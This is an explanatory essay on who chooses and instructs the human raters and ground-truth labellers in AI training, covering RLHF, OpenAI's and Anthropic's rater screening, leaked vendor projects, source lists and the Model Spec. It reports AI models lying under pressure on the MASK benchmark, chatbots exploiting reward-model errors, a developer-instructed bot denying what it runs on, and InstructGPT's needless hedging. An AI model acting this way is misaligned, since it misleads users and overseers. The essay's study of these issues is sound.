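# Who Decides What Is True in AI Training: Choosing the Human Raters and Ground-Truth Labellers

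## What do human raters do when a model is trained to be truthful?

Raters are people whom AI companies pay to help train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies also call them annotators, labellers, tutors or trainers, and many hire them through a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages raters. Raters compare answers and pick the better one, mark claims as true or false, correct answers, and write new ones for a model to imitate. Each recorded judgement is a label. The labels and answers that a company treats as correct in training and testing make up its ground truth, whether or not they match the facts. A model learns partly from these labels what a good answer about vaccines or an election looks like, so the choice of raters and their instructions can affect how accurate the model is and perhaps how it leans politically.

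Measuring the size of that effect takes some work. Researchers can show fairly easily that two groups label the same answers differently. To show that this changes the model, they need a second, more expensive experiment that trains a model on each group's labels. Some of the effects people worry about are supported only by argument.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers call this stage pretraining, and it produces a model that can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *RLHF Book Full Text*, the online edition of a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive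 order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Human raters take part in these later stages, which are called post-training.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for using human raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and what work the contractors did.

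The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The developers then trained GPT-3, their pretrained model, to imitate these answers. If a contractor got a fact wrong in an answer, training treated the mistake as correct.

Contractors then compared the model's answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. (Ranking nine answers settles 36 pairs.) The developers used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number that is higher the more likely raters are to prefer that answer. All the answers to a prompt may be wrong, since the winner, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is only better than the alternatives on the screen.

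In the last stage, the chatbot answers some 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model, rather than a person, scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score leads it to exploit the reward model's errors. The whole procedure, which trains a model to produce the answers that raters would prefer, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

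The contractors also gave answers yes/no marks, including one for "hallucination", meaning made-up information. These marks were used in testing, when raters again judged the finished model. They didn't directly teach the model to be truthful, because the published training formula for the reward model includes only the comparisons between answers. Apart from the example answers, the truth of an answer could affect training only by changing how a rater ranked it.

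### What the guidelines asked for

Guidelines are written instructions that tell raters what to reward and which sources to rely on. The guidelines for the final tests of InstructGPT defined a truthful output as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". One of their examples is the question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail. An answer that the reason is "not totally clear" fails, because a truthful answer has to reject the premise that she went to jail.

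The guidelines also covered how to weigh truthfulness against helpfulness. In most cases, raters were to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. But if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, they were to prefer that one, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. Raters had to decide for themselves what counted as "slightly less truthful".

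Ouyang and colleagues told the raters whose rankings trained the reward model to put helpfulness first, above truthfulness. For the final tests of the chatbot, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They explained that putting truth or safety first in training means deciding when a model should refuse to answer, and they left that problem for later.

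### Where raters enter in 2026

Developers have since changed nearly every part of this recipe. For questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems, they can mark the chatbot's answer against an answer key instead of using a reward model. Lambert traces this method from Tülu 3 in 2024, which used it on about 10,000 prompts, to DeepSeek R1 in 2025, which made it the centre of training. Several developers now train specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and merge them into one. DeepSeek V4 was made from more than ten. For long answers that can't be marked against a single reference answer, a developer may use a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a number of points. Either a human rater or an AI grader, a model that scores answers, can apply the rubric.

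It is uncertain how much human judgement remains in training. Lambert gave an estimate in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast episode of June 2026. He thought that developers now make little use of human-written example answers and probably still use some human comparisons, but he guessed that machine-generated comparisons play a much bigger part. Reward models are still used but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He was describing what is publicly known, and the leading companies have not published their full recipes. Even with an answer key, somebody has to decide which answers go into it, which is much harder for a disputed historical claim than for a sum.

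### Truthful and honest

People often use "truthful" and "honest" as synonyms, and for raters the difference is large. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define them this way:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.

A rater checks truthfulness by comparing a model's statement with the facts. This may be slow, and the rater may get it wrong, but the task is clear. Checking honesty would require comparing the statement with what the model itself represents as true, which the rater can't see. Ouyang and colleagues wanted an honest model but concluded that "we can't infer its beliefs", so they measured truthfulness instead.

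Telling a lie from a mistake is possible, but it takes more than a rater reading an answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief operationally, as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The test puts the model under pressure, for example by requesting a press statement that would read better with a false claim in it. Separately, the model is asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two indirect questions added when the answer is yes or no. The statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, and the neutral answers count as inaccurate if they contradict the facts.

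Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Among early 2025 models, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. An AI grader extracted the claims, and its verdicts matched the researchers' in 86% of a sample of 150, so small differences between models aren't reliable. The gap between the two correlations is far too wide to be explained by grading errors.

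This design scores honesty by comparing the model with itself, so it needs no ground truth. Accuracy is scored against a reference answer, so the result depends on whoever wrote that answer. Ren and colleagues kept to verifiable facts and left out anything widely debated. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a company training a general chatbot cannot leave debated questions out.

Evans and colleagues point out that if training rewards both a false statement and honesty, a model can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A rater who approves a false answer may therefore be helping to produce either a model that says what it does not believe or one that is sincerely wrong, and both would give the same answer.

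### How preferences become a score

The step from rankings to a reward model has a simple mathematical core, the Bradley–Terry model. Statisticians have applied it since the 1950s to predict who wins in board games and sports, as Sun, Shen and Ton note. Give each answer a reward r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

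If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Training sets the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of raters prefers A, the best-fitting gap is r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks whether people lose most of their body heat through the head. Answer A says yes without qualification and gives a figure. Answer B says that this is probably a myth and that the head loses heat roughly in proportion to its size, depending on what else is covered. A is false and B is true. If 70% of the raters prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of the false answer. If only 40% of another pool of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and training favours the true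 answer. The result changes with the raters because the formula has no term for how heat loss works.

Reinforcement learning then widens the gap. Training penalises the chatbot for drifting from its starting point, and the penalty is a coefficient β times a measure of distance. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the chatbot giving A rather than B are the starting odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1, the 70% pool multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 4,800, while the 40% pool divides them by about 58. Real training runs may not reach the optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect but don't predict its size. Still, a chatbot trained on a pool split 70 to 30 may give the false answer nearly every time, and its rate will not in general be 70%.

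The example also simplifies by storing a separate gap for each question. A real reward model fits one set of weights to all the comparisons, so it picks up whatever features tend to go with winning. If a confident tone wins often enough, it will raise scores even on questions that no rater saw.

Research suggests that raters could favour the confident falsehood. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers in a cautious or an authoritative voice and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The crowdworkers missed errors that the researchers found by careful marking, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident. Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although better answers may simply sound more assertive. This evidence is about labels, and the 70% in the example is made up.

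RLHF does not necessarily make models less truthful on balance. On tasks such as summarising, where a rater can check an answer against the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The worry is limited to questions where a false answer is attractive and the rater can't quickly catch it.

### Four decisions

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sorts a developer's choices about raters into four groups: selection (who rates), instructions (what raters are told to reward), validation (how their work is checked) and aggregation (how their labels are combined). The body-heat example depends on all four.

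Changing the raters moved the gap from 0.85 to −0.41. A developer can screen candidate raters for knowledge or for agreement with its own staff, and the two methods may select different people.

Changing the instructions might achieve as much as replacing the raters. Telling raters in the guidelines to look up factual claims, and never to mark an answer down for justified doubt, could plausibly make the 70% pool more like the 40% one.

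Checks on raters usually rely on gold items, which are tasks whose answers the designers have fixed in advance, or on inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same label to the same item. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Raters can score well on either measure even when their labels are false. Gold items test whether a rater agrees with the designers, who may be wrong, and raters who share a misconception will agree with one another. Hosking and colleagues inserted answers that belonged to a different question, and their crowdworkers rated these lower over 97% of the time. This shows that the crowdworkers were paying attention, but they still missed factual errors.

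Combining the labels can erase the difference between a narrow majority and a near-consensus. The calculation above kept the split of 70 to 30. If the developer takes a majority vote first, that pool and one split 51 to 49 both yield the label "A is better". Only the rest of the data and the training settings then limit the fitted gap. Coyne considers a yes-or-no verdict defensible for objective facts, based on the Marquis de Condorcet's argument that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of many voters is even more likely to be right. The argument also requires voters to err independently. When most raters believe the same confident but wrong answer, adding more raters makes the wrong verdict more likely.

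## Who chooses the raters, and how?

AI companies now usually ask a vendor to find raters. The vendor may pass the search on to a recruiting firm, and a computer program may interview the applicants. Some projects also test applicants' knowledge. Accepted raters can still lose the work at short notice if the AI company ends the project or the vendor finds fault with what they did. The researchers who train the model may never meet the raters.

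In 2022 researchers did much more of the choosing themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, each published an account of how they chose raters, and their methods were nearly opposite.

### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started with a pool of candidates from Upwork and Scale AI and chose their contractors on four criteria:

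- Candidates flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were violent or political. The researchers compared these flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
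- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but, for legal reasons, couldn't hire people on demographic grounds.

OpenAI set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement with the researchers on the flags and comparisons, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. It made the final choice subjectively, partly because the self-assessments were subjective too.

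None of these criteria directly tests whether a candidate can tell a true claim from a false one. The ranking exercise comes closest. A researcher who noticed a factual error in an answer would presumably rank that answer lower, and a candidate would have to notice the error too to agree. But if the researcher missed the error, a candidate who caught it and ranked the answer lower would lose marks for disagreeing.

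Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to the contractors' preferences. They wrote the guidelines for the contractors, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with it.

Coyne describes raters as an extension of the designers when they apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time for. Testing candidates against the designers' own labels is a sign that a company sees raters this way. A company that wanted independent evidence about facts would choose raters for what they know, while one that wanted raters to have some authority over the model, as representatives of the public, would draw a random or representative sample.

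Extension seems reasonable for questions of tone or company policy. For factual questions it works only as far as the researchers know the answers.

It isn't clear that the screening made much difference. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test, and used them only to judge finished models. These unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In another experiment, the researchers divided the screened contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The reward models predicted those groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the remaining group's choices with 69.6%.

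So replacing some raters with others from the same source changed little, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for truthfulness. The test was meant to find people who were good with sensitive material, whereas the comparison measured overall preference. InstructGPT was also so much better than GPT-3 that almost any group might have preferred it. Both groups came through the same two vendors, and a pool of doctors, or of people from a different country, could have given different results.

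### Choosing raters who write well

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's looser method. The researchers sought workers in the United States who held the "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with Anthropic's models and choose between two replies at each turn. They had also tried the general and international pools and thought the quality considerably lower, but they based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study.

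About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers evaluated only those. They looked mainly at how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations were, then listed the people they wanted to keep working with. They also hired through Upwork, with similarly light vetting. This gave them about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, although the Mechanical Turk workers did most of the work. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations.

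Anthropic did not filter workers by whether they agreed with its researchers. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies, and writing was easy to spot-check. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lighter checks. (It was a small crowd, given how much of the data came from 20 people.)

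They also had a practical objection to the usual checks. Gold items need a common set of tasks that many raters can do, but each worker had different conversations with models that changed about once a week. When the researchers had workers review one another's conversations, workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better reply was harder to pick. Filtering by agreement might have removed some of the workers whose conversations were most useful.

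Bai and colleagues afterwards checked a sample of about 320 comparisons and found that they and the workers had made the same choice about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. The researchers called this poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. The figure also doesn't show who was right when the two groups disagreed.

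The workers Anthropic chose for their writing did little fact-checking, as the researchers had expected. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" and, in its longer instructions, asked them to check specific claims and be suspicious of web links, since the model often made them up. Workers still often preferred replies with broken links, though they could have found the problem in seconds by clicking.

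The effect on the trained models is less clear. Anthropic tested its reward model on pairs of replies that researchers had written, and the three cases it got most confidently wrong were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The assistant admits in one reply that it doesn't know, and in the other gives a fluent explanation that puts the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the fluent reply much higher. It had been trained only on text written by models, so unfamiliar text may explain part of the mistake. But RLHF improved the scores of Anthropic's larger models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions.

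Neither result shows how much the choice of raters mattered, because Anthropic did not train a second model on labels from differently chosen people. It is also hard to say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had the better method in 2022, because they used different models, tasks and instructions.

### Project Lily and its middlemen

More recent arrangements are known mostly from leaks. The best documented is Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for work in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes the work using the project's instruction guides, chat channels and prompts.

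OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who rate replies to users' prompts. Each contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises a set of replies. Because contractors choose their own tasks, whether they know the subject may depend on which prompts they open.

At least two firms stand between OpenAI and the contractors. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which relays the 404 Media investigation, reports that Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the contractors and that Mercor, one of the large vendors, handles payment. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the same investigation, reports that Mercor organises the work and uses Crossing Hurdles as its recruiter. If Mercor organises the work, it probably sets at least some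 of the entry requirements, but if it only handles payment, it has no say in who is chosen. In either case, OpenAI decides what the work is, and the guidelines come with the project.

One contractor said the job pays more than $50 an hour, and that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted each other. This limits what careful recruitment can achieve, because a rater who matches the instructions one month may not match them the next.

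The contractors mostly judge style. They mark ChatGPT down for flattery, too many emojis, stock "AI-speak" and claims to personal experience, such as a reply that begins "as a chef, I like to". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says they don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Its guess that at least one other team probably does is reasonable. Accuracy is still part of the stated ideal, since one of the guides that Cox saw calls for "helpful and accurate assistance".

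Whether a mistake is obvious depends on who is reading. A wrong drug dose may be obvious to a nurse but not to a copywriter. So the choice of raters affects accuracy even in a project that mainly concerns style. How much it matters depends on how OpenAI combines these scores with other checks, and the leaked material doesn't even identify the model the contractors are helping to train.

OpenAI's competitors also use human reviewers. Google warns Gemini users on its privacy page that people may read some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review of chats to improve Claude when users have turned on a setting that allows it. Users can't tell from these statements who the reviewers are or how the company or its vendor picked them.

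### Interviews by software

Bianet, a Turkish news site, investigated how vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 hire people in 2026. It found that applicants typically have a video interview with an AI avatar named something like Zara or Alex. The software assesses the technical depth of their answers. It also counts "ums" and words per minute, and treats pacing and enunciation as signs of logical thinking.

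The interview may favour fluent speakers, who are not necessarily careful readers, and a rater's main task is to read. Someone who pauses to consider whether a claim is true might score worse than someone who answers smoothly at once. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in confident-sounding text, so it would be unfortunate if vendors also chose raters for sounding confident. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because they can't see how the software weighs delivery against the technical part of the interview, which may count for much more.

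Applicants can't tell either. Bianet quotes a Reddit thread in which people with doctorates and experience of AI training say they have failed to get contracts and can see no pattern in who succeeds. People who fail are more likely to post about it, so the thread doesn't show that the interviews are arbitrary.

Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. That figure doesn't show that it picks good raters, because a vendor that chose at random would have the same acceptance rate with the same number of applicants and places. Testing whether the interview selects better raters would require comparing the labels of people who passed with those of people who failed, ideally on items with known answers. OpenAI did something similar in 2022 when it hired unscreened raters alongside screened ones, and the screened group did not do noticeably better.

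A test of relevant knowledge is easier to defend. Particle.news' *OpenAI Taps 100+ Ex-Bankers for 'Project Mercury' to Train AI* summarises a Bloomberg report on an OpenAI project that pays former investment bankers about $150 an hour to write prompts, build financial models and improve the AI's attempts at the same work. Applicants have a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then take tests on financial statements and modelling. OpenAI is looking for expertise it may lack in-house, so the raters are closer to Coyne's independent evidence than to an extension of the researchers. It also helps that accountants largely agree on what a correct balance sheet looks like. It is much less clear who should set the entrance test for rating answers about immigration or the origins of a war.

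Even well-qualified raters need time to use what they know, and the client often decides how much time they get. A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria passed an automated interview and joined a project for a leading AI lab. The client later sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive she describes would discourage raters from looking up doubtful claims.

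### Who rates the cardiology question?

After choosing raters, a company must decide which of them see which questions. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. Anthropic's workers started their own conversations, so they could stay with subjects they knew. Google's contractors could once avoid unfamiliar subjects too, but Google reportedly took away most of that choice in December 2024.

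The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that supplied people to rate answers from Google's Gemini models. Their guidelines had told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. TechCrunch then obtained internal guidance that reversed this instruction. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new text as "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they didn't know the field. They could now skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

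Google changed the rule on which questions contractors could skip, and GlobalLogic announced the change, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. A contractor with no scientific background could previously skip a specialised question about cardiology, but now had to rate the answer. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to "someone better".

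Google replied that raters check content but also comment on style and format, which a person can judge without knowing the subject. A spokesperson said that the new wording wouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking people to rate only what they understood. Google added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help it measure how well its systems are working.

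If that is right, Google was using these ratings to test Gemini, not to train it, so a layperson who approved a false answer about heart disease would not be pushing the model towards that answer. But companies use test results to decide what to fix and which version to release. Suppose one version gives more accurate medical answers and another gives smoother ones. If most raters can't judge the medicine, the smoother version may score higher, even when Google pools many ratings. Google could avoid this by scoring style and accuracy separately, or by giving less weight to ratings that carry the note about missing knowledge. It is unclear whether it did either.

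The old rule was also flawed, because it relied on raters to know the limits of their knowledge. If a pool contains no cardiologist, raters will skip a cardiology question until it reaches someone who feels able to answer, and that person may be overconfident. Forbidding skips at least prevents this. Finding a cardiologist would be better, but it costs more, and only Google and its vendor could have done it.

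### How raters lose the work

Raters also leave the pool, often involuntarily, and this changes whose judgement the labels reflect, just as hiring does.

Sometimes the client ends the project. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Mercor contractors had been comparing model answers for Meta when the project stopped unexpectedly. Mercor responded that it tells people throughout that the work is temporary. In April 2026, Meta ended its relationship with Mercor after a data breach, according to IBTimes Australia. A consultant for the Russian search company Yandex told Bianet that he and a team of 30 learned by email that a project he had worked on for two years was over. Such decisions may have nothing to do with how well people rated. A company that switches vendors gets different raters, whether or not it wanted them.

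Vendors also remove individual raters. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes Mercor as saying that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Other contractors look for signs of AI use, so a rater's place can depend partly on a colleague's suspicions. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes internal guidance that tells these reviewers not to reveal why they suspect someone. Withholding the reasons makes cheating harder to hide, but it must also make it harder for wrongly accused raters to defend themselves.

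Removing raters for unusual labels is riskier for truthfulness than removing them for cheating. Coyne says developers have to decide whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected responses. Most such responses are probably errors or carelessness, but some will come from the one person who knew that the popular answer was false. A company can tell these apart only by checking the facts independently, and it would have little need for raters if it could do that for every task.

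xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives the clearest example of a developer changing its pool on purpose. It has its own large team of raters, whom it calls tutors, to help train its chatbot Grok. On the evening of Friday 12 September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of them by email, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, which relays a Business Insider report. They lost access to xAI's systems after receiving the notice, although xAI said that it would pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November. The cuts fell on generalist tutors. xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, and it advertised for people across science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

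This could well make labels in those fields more accurate, since a physicist will catch physics errors that a generalist would miss. But Grok's users also ask about news, history and politics. On those subjects an engineering specialist is a layperson, like the GlobalLogic contractor with the cardiology question, and may have less practice than the generalists xAI let go.

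## Who writes the instructions and decides which sources to trust?

A physicist and a generalist may disagree about an answer and still give it the same label, because they follow the same guidelines on what to prefer. As far as papers and leaks show, AI companies write most of these guidelines themselves, though vendors sometimes add their own. A rater who follows them faithfully is mostly recording the writers' decisions, which may cover what counts as truthful, when a helpful answer should be preferred to a more accurate one, which websites can settle a factual question, and which disputes have two sides worth presenting.

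### When guidelines reward doubt

In its guidelines for the final tests of InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters the answers to some questions, such as whether Hillary Clinton went to jail. For others, it gave them little guidance. It warned against "information with questionable authenticity", but the part of the guidelines printed in the paper names no newspaper, encyclopedia or government agency for raters to consult. The standard for summaries was narrower. An answer shouldn't add details missing from the supplied text, so a faithful summary of a false article would meet the standard.

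The best hint that an instruction changed the model is InstructGPT's hedging. OpenAI told its contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting what one doesn't know, and Ouyang and colleagues then noticed that InstructGPT hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and brought up the density of the cannonball before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspected that contractors had favoured hedging because of the instruction, and that the reward model had picked this up. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't train a second model without the instruction. The pumpkin answer contains little that is false, but it is still worse than saying plainly that the pumpkin will probably burst.

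InstructGPT had the opposite problem with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the model went along with such questions because few of its training prompts contained false premises. Even a good rule has little effect on training if raters rarely see a case it covers. OpenAI was still working on the wording four years later, when its *Model Release Notes* listed an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how its models should handle false or unsupported premises.

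### Questions from raters

No set of guidelines covers every case, so raters ask questions. The InstructGPT researchers answered them in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that turned out to be confusing or inconsistent. Such answers settle one case and guide later ones, a little like court rulings, but an outsider who reads only the guidelines will miss them.

Raters can also find guidelines clear and still apply them differently. When OpenAI surveyed its contractors, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made their task clear, yet the contractors often ranked answers differently. Some of this disagreement must come from taste, and some may come from different readings of the same rule. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so one person's reading usually decided the label.

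### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI now sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) devotes a chapter to truth and contested topics, under the title "Seek the truth together". (OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since, so some of the wording may have changed.)

The chapter has different rules for factual and moral questions. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the laws, norms and cultural views involved without taking a side. Fundamental human rights are an exception, so if asked whether slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that slavery is wrong.

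The rule on factual questions doesn't list the reliable sources, and it leaves some room for dispute about how to weigh them. When a topic has several sides, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures usually go together, but some claims are widely accepted and poorly supported, such as the claim that people lose most of their body heat through the head. A rater applying this rule would have to decide which measure counts for more, and whose acceptance matters.

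OpenAI also forbids false neutrality. If a question has no valid opposing view, the model should answer it plainly. One example in the Spec is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The correct reply is an unqualified yes, and calling it a complex question with many perspectives is a violation. If the question is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model should give arguments on both sides. Few people would object to either classification, but for many other questions, people disagree about whether a legitimate opposing view still exists, and whoever classifies the question decides a good part of the answer.

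Under the Spec, the model by default shouldn't state things it knows to be untrue or withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, but developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override this with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company wants to hide that its bot, Fred, is built on GPT-4. When a user asks Fred whether it runs on GPT-4, the reply that complies with the Spec is that it isn't sure. Anyone grading answers against the Spec would therefore have to approve a false statement. OpenAI warns developers that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a stronger promise about OpenAI's own products, that the company will never intentionally use its hidden instructions to ChatGPT to compromise objectivity.

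According to the same account, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and dozens of employees have contributed text. Staff from research, safety, legal, communications and other departments give input, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI also collects public comments and has changed the text in response. This process is much broader than the one for InstructGPT's guidelines, which the researchers wrote themselves.

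If lawyers and communications staff help write the rules, the rules may serve the company as well as the truth. One of the three goals at the start of OpenAI's Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. But OpenAI also requires its models to write criticism of the company when a user asks for it, which reduces this concern somewhat.

### Do raters work from the Model Spec?

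OpenAI originally planned to use its *Model Spec* as guidelines for researchers and for the labellers who create RLHF data. Both the first draft (2024) and OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describe this plan. OpenAI had not yet used the draft this way, although it had based parts of it on documents it already used for RLHF, including guidelines for labellers.

The contractors on Project Lily work from their own instruction guides. It is unclear whether these guides translate the Spec into practical steps or cover matters of style that the Spec barely touches. OpenAI describes the Spec as a statement of the behaviour it wants and leaves out details of how it trains each behaviour, including some internal policy distinctions, so a rater's guidelines could easily be longer and more specific than the public document.

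The Spec can shape what counts as a good answer even if no rater reads it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. These tests can reveal when a model ignores a rule, but they are less likely to reveal that a rule is bad, because a model that follows it will pass.

### The websites that Surge AI allowed

The Model Spec does not define "reliable sources". Surge AI, a large vendor, was much more specific when its workers helped train Claude. *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI* (Price, 2025) relays a July 2025 Business Insider report on an internal Surge spreadsheet that named the websites workers should use and those they should avoid.

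According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet listed more than 120 permitted sites and more than 50 barred ones. Workers could use the permitted sites, which included Harvard University, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health, when they wrote prompts and answers. Surge left the file publicly accessible on Google Drive until Business Insider pointed this out. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* also names Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine* as permitted sources, and *The New York Times* and Reddit as barred ones.

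Concerns about reliability could explain why Reddit is on the barred list, since anyone can post anything there, but they are a poor explanation for barring *The New York Times* when Surge allowed Bloomberg, another large news organisation with professional editors.

Licensing may explain more. The *Times* had been suing OpenAI over the use of its articles since 2023, and Reddit had sued Anthropic in June 2025, a few weeks before the spreadsheet became public. A vendor could reasonably want to keep these publishers' text out of training data, even if it is accurate. But this explanation isn't complete either, because Bloomberg also charges for its articles and Surge allowed it, so perhaps Surge had different reasons for different entries.

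If the best account of an event is an investigation by the *Times*, a worker who follows the list can't use it, even if Surge barred the paper only to avoid a lawsuit. A legal precaution can therefore keep facts out of training without anyone having decided that they are doubtful.

It is also unclear who chose the sources. Anthropic said that a vendor had created the document "without our involvement" and that it hadn't known about the spreadsheet. Surge declined to comment on this. If Anthropic's account is right, a contractor selected sources for one of the best-known chatbots without its developer's knowledge. Another possibility is that Anthropic gave Surge general instructions about reliability or copyright, and Surge turned them into a list of names. No one has shown that the list changed what Claude says. Claude's pretraining had already covered a large part of the internet, and the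 spreadsheet applied only to the answers these workers wrote.

### One answer under two lists

A source list could have a larger effect if raters also used it to check answers. In an invented example, a user asks whether magnesium tablets help older people sleep. The official health website says the evidence is too weak to recommend the tablets, but a newer review in a medical journal pools several trials and reports that older people who took magnesium fell asleep somewhat sooner.

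A company gives one group of raters a list of government and hospital websites and a second group a list of medical journals. Both groups have instructions to count a claim as supported only if they can find it in a permitted source.

| Model's answer | Government and hospital list | Medical journal list |
|---|---|---|
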